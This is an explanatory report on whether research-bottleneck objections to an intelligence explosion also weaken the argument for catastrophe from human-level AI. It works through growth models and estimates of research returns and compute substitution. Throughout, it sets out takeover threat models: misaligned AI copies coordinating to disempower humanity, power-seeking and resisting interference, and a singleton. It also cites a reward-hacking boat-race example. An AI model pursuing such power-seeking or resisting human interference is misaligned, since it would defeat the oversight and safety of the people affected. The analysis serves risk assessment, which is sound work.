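# Do research bottlenecks that count against an intelligence explosion also count against catastrophe from human-level AI?

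## What are the two arguments, and what does each assume?

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, including permanent loss of control. The best-known argument for this view relies on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress happen in months or less. A second argument requires no explosion, only AI about as able as a skilled person, running in enormous numbers and pursuing aims nobody intended. Critics of the intelligence explosion point out that research gets harder as it advances, that experiments use scarce computing power, and that factories take years to build. Whether those points also count against the second argument depends on what each argument assumes.

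### The vocabulary

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that determine how the system turns input into output. Developers obtain the weights by training. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that later attempts score better. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power, or compute, while running the finished model takes far less. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs next to nothing for one more person to run. Once a model is trained, its owner can run as many instances of it, or copies, as the available chips allow. All copies share the same weights, even when they are doing different work.

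Human-level AI here means a system that can do about what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, a standard taken from Karnofsky. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly explains as AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human in almost every domain. Writers differ on how much more capable it must be, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the gap. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) collects some proposals, including two to three orders of magnitude above the human level and a gap as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse.

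A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce misalignment by accident. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for in-game points. It steered in circles collecting points instead of racing. Misalignment differs from loss of control, because sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system in check, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

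### The explosion argument

Thorstad reconstructs this argument from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

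Thorstad gives the idea a stricter form, which he and others call the singularity hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement. The growth will continue until it causes a break in human history, leaving machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans in control of humanity's future. On one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in under 18. This is a stronger claim than the phrase "intelligence explosion" has to imply. If a decade of progress happened in a few months and then levelled off, that would be an explosion in the looser sense but would not satisfy Thorstad's hypothesis.

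Bostrom thinks the transition to superintelligence will probably take from minutes to years, and that at this speed one project is likely to get so far ahead that no rival can catch up. He calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". The leading system would also have what he calls "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to out-plan any human opponent or invent overwhelming weapons. It could use these to become a "singleton", the only decision-maker at the global level.

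The argument also relies on two theses about the system's goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, staying in operation, gaining resources and resisting interference are useful for nearly every final goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computers. On this argument, a superintelligent singleton with arbitrary aims has both a reason to push humanity aside and the means to do it.

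Both theses about goals have critics. Some philosophers argue that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise the monstrous ones. Others argue that only some of the supposedly universal sub-goals are useful for most ends. But neither thesis depends on how fast AI improves. A system no smarter than a good engineer could also have strange aims, and money would be just as useful to it. So someone can reject the explosion argument's claim about rapid improvement and still use its claims about goals.

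### The human-level argument

Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's picture and then sets it aside. He assumes instead that AI systems have roughly human abilities and no more. Because training a system takes so much more computing power than running it, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, by his estimate. Each copy might match a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. He asks the reader to imagine a fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, as numerous as the people on Earth, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about that, and so they should worry about the copies.

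Bales and colleagues distinguish "supercapability", which is power through abilities beyond the human range, from "supernumerosity", which is power through large numbers of capable systems, provided that they cooperate. They treat an intelligence explosion as one possible source of supercapable systems and examine it separately from why AI might seek power.

Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research cheaper ways of running themselves, which might set off explosive growth in their numbers. His starting population doesn't depend on this further growth, which relies on reasoning from the explosion argument.

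His post is the best-known statement of the human-level argument, but it is only part of one. It takes for granted that the systems are hostile and coordinated, "for some weird reason", and argues that in that case they could win. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplies a longer chain. In his version it becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents, and there are strong incentives to do so. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than agents that would but look attractive to deploy anyway. Some of the deployed agents do seek power, the problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered, and this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith also pulls apart several notions that people tend to run together:

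- a fast rise in AI capabilities;
- a rise that breaks with past trends;
- a rise that leaves one actor far ahead of the rest;
- an explosion driven by feedback from AI to AI research;
- a single system that repeatedly improves itself.

For example, progress could be fast and still follow past trends, with no one far ahead. He thinks serious risk can arise without any of the five. Unlike Karnofsky's, his agents are somewhat above human level, because they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion.

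*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, into four parts: capabilities, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. Neither this version nor Carlsmith's has a separate premise for the number of copies. That is a problem here because an objection about research might apply to how many copies run but not to what they would do. The six-premise version below is new to this report.

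1. *Arrival.* Developers build human-level AI.
2. *Numbers.* Very many copies of it run at the same time.
3. *Misalignment.* The copies pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend and would reject.
4. *Joint action.* Enough of them work together against human interests, instead of acting alone, pulling in different directions or giving one another away.
5. *Sufficiency.* Acting together, they could permanently disempower or kill humanity, although none of them is much more able than a person.
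6. *Failed response.* People do not stop them in time.

Sufficiency and failed response differ in timing, though they can look like the same claim. Sufficiency is about who would win a contest between the copies and humanity, while failed response is about everything people might do beforehand to prevent one, such as noticing the danger, limiting how the systems are used, or fixing their aims.

The conclusion needs all six premises, so an objection that makes any one of them less likely weakens the whole argument. The premises also depend on each other. If far fewer copies run, the numbers premise becomes less likely, and so does the sufficiency premise, because a small population has a harder time defeating a large one.

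### Where the two arguments part

According to Bales and colleagues, David Chalmers, another philosopher who has defended the singularity hypothesis, argues that there will be AI at the human level, then AI that surpasses most humans, and then AI far beyond any human. Of these claims, the human-level argument needs only the first. Only the explosion argument requires that AI research done by AI keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, that the result be superintelligent, or that one project leave all the others behind.

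The human-level argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, but it makes other doubtful assumptions that the explosion argument avoids. It assumes that a hundred million separate copies of an AI will cooperate, whereas a singleton needs no allies. It also assumes that someone has paid for the chips those copies run on.

There are three kinds of objection to an intelligence explosion. The first is diminishing returns. The easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more research effort than the last. The second is bottlenecks. Research needs several inputs at once, including compute for experiments, and the scarcest input limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. The third is physical constraints. Mines, chip factories and power supplies take time to build, and the laws of physics limit what hardware can do.

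Thorstad aims these objections almost entirely at the growth claims. He grants for the sake of argument that artificial agents may approach human intelligence. He also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He thinks they become a problem when research has to improve AI by many orders of magnitude, because even a mild decline in productivity compounds over many cycles. Human-level AI may be only a small step beyond current knowledge or a good deal further, but it certainly requires less progress than an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

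Even if the objections show that there will be no explosion, they don't show that there will be no catastrophe. An argument of the form "if there is an explosion, catastrophe follows" implies nothing about a world without one, and refuting one route to a conclusion leaves any other route open. But people whose worry rested partly on the explosion should now worry less, in proportion to how much it rested there. Harris, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, says that doubt about the singularity spreads to doubt about existential risk insofar as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is what drives the concern.

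Thorstad claims no more than this, and he commends attempts to build arguments that do not need the singularity hypothesis. But in an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained of people who answer his objections by quietly retreating to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, in which growth need not accelerate and machines need not far surpass humans. He said this is a different claim that needs its own discussion. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson openly defend a weak version, which they maintain is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and much easier to support. These positions are compatible, because a weaker claim may be both new and worrying, and its defenders still have to argue for it.

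### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad writes that arguments for AI catastrophe that don't rely on an intelligence explosion face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments did not. The hurdles concern time, power and urgency.

If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and humanity has time to learn and react. An argument for catastrophe that relies on a singleton must therefore show how one could still form. The human-level argument doesn't have to, because it relies on AIs acting together instead. But it does assume that humanity fails to respond, so the extra time to learn and react is directly relevant to it.

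The hurdle about power challenges the sufficiency claim. Without cognitive superpowers, AI systems would have to rely on more ordinary means, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad finds that nobody has yet shown in enough detail how these could together end humanity or destroy its prospects. This looks like the hardest of the three hurdles to clear, because it challenges the very claim Karnofsky tries to establish in his post.

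A different objection concerns urgency. If the danger is remote, safety work on today's systems may be useless for tomorrow's, and later generations will be better informed and better able to pay for it. This objection challenges none of the six premises. It concerns how much to do now, and someone could accept it fully and still believe that the catastrophe will eventually come. It also applies only if the danger is remote. Rejecting the intelligence explosion does not by itself show that, because any path that leads through human-level AI to superintelligence reaches human-level AI first.

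## How far do diminishing research returns limit self-improvement?

The objection from diminishing returns rests on work by economists, who have measured returns to research in several industries and found that they diminish in most. Whether diminishing returns would stop AI systems from improving AI faster and faster depends on how sharply returns fall, and a short calculation shows how sharp the fall would have to be.

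### Why ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught are near the surface and bite at anything, but the remaining ones are deeper and warier, and take days to catch instead of minutes. Research productivity, the progress that a fixed amount of research effort yields, likewise falls once researchers have made the easy discoveries.

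Thorstad gives examples from three industries. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. The law held from 1971 to 2014, but Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold over the same period. The industry kept up the pace only by adding far more labour and capital, which Thorstad thinks it cannot do for much longer.

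AIs that do research might avoid part of this decline in productivity. One reason for the decline is that people must master an ever larger stock of knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at absorbing knowledge. But Thorstad argues that productivity falls mainly because the remaining problems are harder for anyone to solve. That seems right, and the main models of self-improving AI accept it.

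Some economists dispute the general pattern. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the returns to research and development (R&D) rose sharply. Productivity still stagnated, according to the paper, because R&D results became obsolete faster. Manufacturing firms are a poor guide to AI laboratories, but the finding is a reason not to assume that research productivity must fall.

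### Harder does not have to mean slower

Each advance can take more work than the last without taking more time, if the workforce is growing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a simplified example. One AI system, running on a fixed stock of hardware, writes one research paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two copies, which write two papers a month. The next doubling of efficiency takes more papers, because the easy ideas have gone. The table compares a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes one and a half times as many.

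| Doubling of efficiency | Copies at work | Papers, if the number triples | Months | Papers, if the number rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress can slow down or speed up as ideas get harder to find. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows, and each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last. If each requires only 50 percent more papers, progress speeds up, and the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number would fit into eight months, though nobody expects that to happen because physical limits would intervene. The dividing line is a factor of two. If the required work grows by less than that each time, the extra AI copies more than make up for it.

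By this test, the semiconductor figures look much less discouraging. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes 21 or 22 doublings. If the eighteen-fold rise in effort was spread evenly over them, each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the last, far below the 100 percent at which a self-improvement loop would start to slow down. This comparison somewhat overstates the loop's prospects. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, whereas a loop that runs on software alone would add only researchers. Still, the semiconductor figures, the best-known statistic in the case for diminishing returns, are weak evidence that such a loop would slow down.

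### The standard model

Economists have a standard equation for this contest between harder ideas and more researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* credits it to a 1995 paper by Jones. Leaving out a constant, it is:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^l

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

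growth rate of A = A^(−b) × E^l

The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If software quality doubles while research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^b, so it halves when b is 1. The number l measures the returns to adding researchers. If effort doubles while quality stays the same, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^l, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast when l is 1. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, l is below 1.

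While people do the research, steady growth requires E^l to rise as fast as A^b, which is why chip companies had to keep hiring. Full automation changes the source of E. Better software now means more or better artificial researchers, so effort grows in proportion to quality: E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = k^l × A^(l−b)

If l is larger than b, the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If l is smaller, the growth rate falls, although the software still improves and the same hardware still runs more and more copies. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = l/b, known as the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the table, where l is 1, tripling the papers corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and raising them by half corresponds to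 an r of about 1.7.

The loop in this model begins only when AI systems do all AI research. By then, AI is already at about human level, at least in AI research. A low r therefore limits how fast AI improves after that point, but does not rule out human-level AI. Diminishing returns could still delay its arrival by slowing the research people do beforehand.

### More copies or better ones

Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways that software can improve. It is easy to justify treating the first as a proportional increase in research effort, but hard to justify this for the second. The first is inference efficiency, which means that a system of a given ability needs less computing power to run. Halving that requirement lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The second is training efficiency, which means that developers can train more capable systems with the same computing power.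 The number of researchers then stays the same but each is better, so measuring the increase in research effort requires deciding how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to training efficiency, and admit that the assumption is questionable.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Similarly, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If this relationship holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power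 to grow faster than exponentially.

How damaging this is depends on how intelligence is measured. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a fixed gain in Elo multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds, and it isn't obvious which of the two better represents intelligence. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and writes that nobody has supplied a plausible one. One candidate is now the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by the time a human expert would take. Chan and colleagues report that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 has doubled about every three. Task length is more relevant to automating research than a chess rating is, but it isn't the same as intelligence, and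 developers achieved the growth with rapidly growing inputs, so it meets only part of Thorstad's challenge.

The objection also concerns only how intelligent each system is. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a system, however slowly intelligence rises with computing power. The objection therefore counts against superintelligence much more than against a large population of human-level systems.

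### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly before AI research is fully automated, so researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software quality doubled more often than effort did, r was above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. They measured software quality by training efficiency and used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, where progress would accelerate, but the uncertainty is large. They give 90 percent probability to a range of about 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both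 include values at which progress would slow down.

Earlier estimates are similarly scattered. Forethought collects estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, for several kinds of software. The central figures were 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Forethought considers the other four figures less relevant to leading AI systems than the one for computer vision.

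Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on counting papers, using data from OpenAI since late 2022. They estimate that training efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. Giving compute about two thirds of the weight in total research input, they get an r of about 0.96, just low enough for progress to slow. This figure doesn't correct for scarce experiment compute. The simplest version of their correction cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value.

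The estimates based on paper counts favour acceleration, and those based on company data put r almost exactly at the threshold. The evidence is also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Forethought relied on Epoch AI's estimates, and Ho and Whitfill's work is also Epoch AI's. Chan and colleagues took their figures from Ho and Whitfill, and Chan's co-authors include Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report. A flaw in Epoch AI's method would affect all of these publications.

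### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central figures across the three fields gives l = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

1. The difference between l and b is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.
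3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double about 8.5 times, because log₂(10) divided by 0.39 is about 8.5.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to double training efficiency.
5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After about 17 months, when progress is ten times as fast as today, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the first doubling happens at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speed-up that might come from replacing thousands of human researchers with a much larger number of artificial ones. But the same formula also implies infinitely good software after about 19 months, which is implausible and a reason to be careful with the 17-month figure too.

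The value of l also looks suspiciously high. An l of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. But Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that hold research back, and duplicated effort would make l less than 1. If b really is 1.01, any l of 1 or less puts r below 1 and removes the acceleration.

This is less serious than it first appears, because the ratio of l to b can be estimated from a period of steady growth much more precisely than either number alone. An analyst who assumed a lower l would infer a lower b from the same history and arrive at about the same r. But the lower l would lengthen the timetable. With r at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if l is 1 and about 44 months if l is 0.5. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between l and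 b, which is hard to estimate from the data.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The main reason they could be too high is that computing power grew very quickly during the years the data cover, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is much better than its predecessors when training uses a lot of computing power but only slightly better when it uses little. Historical estimates count such gains as results of research, though researchers might not have achieved some of them with a fixed stock of chips.

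Other considerations suggest a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and the surrounding software that lets an AI system use tools. Measuring research effort by the number of researchers may also understate the value of ability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, software that makes each system more capable adds more to research effort than the model assumes. Workarounds for scarce experiment compute would also raise r.

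Measurement problems could make the estimates of r too high or too low. The published estimates use training efficiency, but inference efficiency determines how many artificial researchers can run, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both. Deciding whose effort to count is also hard. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which language models took from computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work, while counting all computer vision papers includes much that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that properly including academic research would raise r, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies. Their measure of software progress is also crude, because they have only an average growth rate and must assume that progress was constant.

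Even a correct estimate of r would describe only the period its data came from. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, and no one knows how much improvement is possible before then.

### The parallelisation limit

Another weakness of the standard equation, which better data would not fix, is that it places no limit on how much research can happen at once. It implies that enough researchers could improve software by any amount in any period, however short. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

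Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, makes this a separate part of the model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He notes that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. More researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many the factory hires today, they will not succeed in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them, and then repeat the process. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, so more engineers could contribute.

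He calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits progress: research effort, or the technology for using that effort all at once. He thinks effort has usually been the scarcer of the two, which would explain why economists could ignore the other. Automation might reverse this, because the number of researchers could then grow extremely fast. He distinguishes three possibilities:

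- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result stands, and r decides whether progress accelerates.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology that the research aims to advance, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

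This makes the historical estimates of r less decisive. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there will be no explosion with fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, as Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers suggest, the outcome still depends on how quickly parallelisation technology advances, which researchers have hardly begun to measure. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making a small language model train faster, to see at what point extra agents stop helping.

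AI research has both features that create such a limit. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments without making any of them shorter. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Artificial researchers should find this coordination easier than people do, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects the switch from human to machine research to bring a large one-time improvement. But copies of one system also share its blind spots, and he writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

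In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected to the paper's assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, because identical copies do not bring the new ideas and backgrounds that new colleagues do. One of the paper's authors answered that a laboratory that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, while every copy of a star researcher is as good as the original. The commenter then agreed that a few copies would raise output roughly in line with their number, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". It is plausible both that copies gain from their consistent quality and that they lose from their lack of variety. The remaining dispute is about very large numbers of copies, for which there are no data. Trammell thinks that developers could eventually train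 copies to differ from one another more than the members of a human team do.

His limit applies to how many copies can usefully work on the same research problem, so it would not constrain a million copies doing unrelated jobs.

### What is left of Thorstad's objection

In May 2024, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied to Thorstad in a comment on Harris's summary, arguing from growth models that growth can accelerate even when returns to innovation diminish strongly. Sevilla said he had read only the summary. Thorstad answered that his paper never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. He had listed them as one of five reasons for doubt, and asked for an argument strong enough to overcome all five.

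The paper warns that even a mild decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds, and it notes that some arguments for the singularity hypothesis build falling productivity into their models. But in an automated loop the workforce compounds too, and r measures whether the workforce grows faster than productivity falls. Without an estimate of r, the warning gives no reason to expect progress to slow down.

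Thorstad's criticisms of particular defenders of the hypothesis are stronger. Bostrom argued that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months on roughly constant effort, so progress must have been getting easier. The eighteen-fold rise in effort per doubling contradicts that. Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent designers always build proportionally more intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, only somewhat better at design than the average person, helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, before any of the easy discoveries had been made, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The standard model depends on neither claim, since it allows each advance to take more effort than the last, provided the number of artificial researchers grows fast enough.

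In the same exchange, Thorstad insisted on distinguishing growth that has jumped to a higher rate from growth whose rate keeps rising. Only the latter fits his definition of the singularity hypothesis. If parallelisation technology lags far enough behind, automation would raise the growth rate only once, and he would be right about the hypothesis even though AI would be improving much faster than it does today.

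His complaint about Chalmers also applies, in a weaker form, to the estimates of r, since they too come from a limited stretch of history. That period does cover a fairly large amount of software improvement. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or about sixteen times, and the calculation by Chan and colleagues needs only nine more doublings. The larger extrapolation is in how fast the research workforce grows. Economists have tested the standard equation on economies whose research inputs rise by a few percent a year, whereas nine doublings in 17 months would multiply the number of artificial researchers about 500-fold.

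## Can compute, unautomated tasks and physical processes stop an explosion?

Growth models built on r treat research effort as one quantity that rises with the number of artificial researchers. But AI research also uses chips for experiments, and researchers have to wait while models train. If the number of chips stays the same, a thousand times as many researchers might speed up progress enormously or hardly at all, depending on whether better thinking can make up for the experiments they can't run.

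### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose a laboratory multiplies its researchers while its experiment compute (the computing power it uses to test ideas) stays fixed. A standard formula for its output, with equal weight on compute K and labour L, is:

output = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

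When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and when σ is zero, output equals the smaller of the two inputs. If K, L and output all start at 1, the extra researchers have these effects:

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with 10,000 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
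| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can achieve any output even with fixed compute. Below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on output. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute, just as extra taxi drivers add nothing without extra taxis.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed a higher threshold, which would be 2 if labour and compute had equal weight. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of human researchers could produce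 an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 therefore nearly rules out an explosion from software alone.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company trying to minimize research costs uses more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and it shifts further if the inputs replace each other easily. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade, and they measured how much compute per employee changed in response.

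In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and scarce compute would not stop an explosion.

The baseline model doesn't account for the growth of the leading AI systems. Researchers who want to know whether an idea will work in a very large model may need to test it in a fairly large one. Whitfill and Wu's other model therefore replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading model. Chips became cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. This model estimates σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable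 from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does nothing to speed up research.

Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The ratio itself now looks doubtful, because in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and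 development compute in 2024 and experiments took the rest. An error in the ratio would not matter if it stayed constant over the years, but nobody knows whether it did.

The baseline result also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that compute eventually limits progress. The margin of error on the second estimate is wide enough that the true value could be above or below 1.

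Which model is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading systems. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but this raises the ceiling only once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. More efficient algorithms don't help in this model, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

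Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and that further research could improve these methods. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of the main training stage has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the most valuable improvements would therefore look unimpressive in a small test.

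AI companies could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing the teams' progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They could use AI agents instead of people to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Informed people currently disagree widely about how much faster labour would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic reckoned that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that labour about five times as fast would be enough. If the pace of progress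 rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, making labour a hundred times faster would speed up progress about 2.4-fold on Anthropic's figure and about sevenfold on Redwood's.

### The tasks that AI cannot do

Even with plentiful compute, work that only people can do might limit progress. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot go any faster, the whole process runs only ten times faster. A ten-week research project would still take one week, however capable the AI that did the other nine weeks' work.

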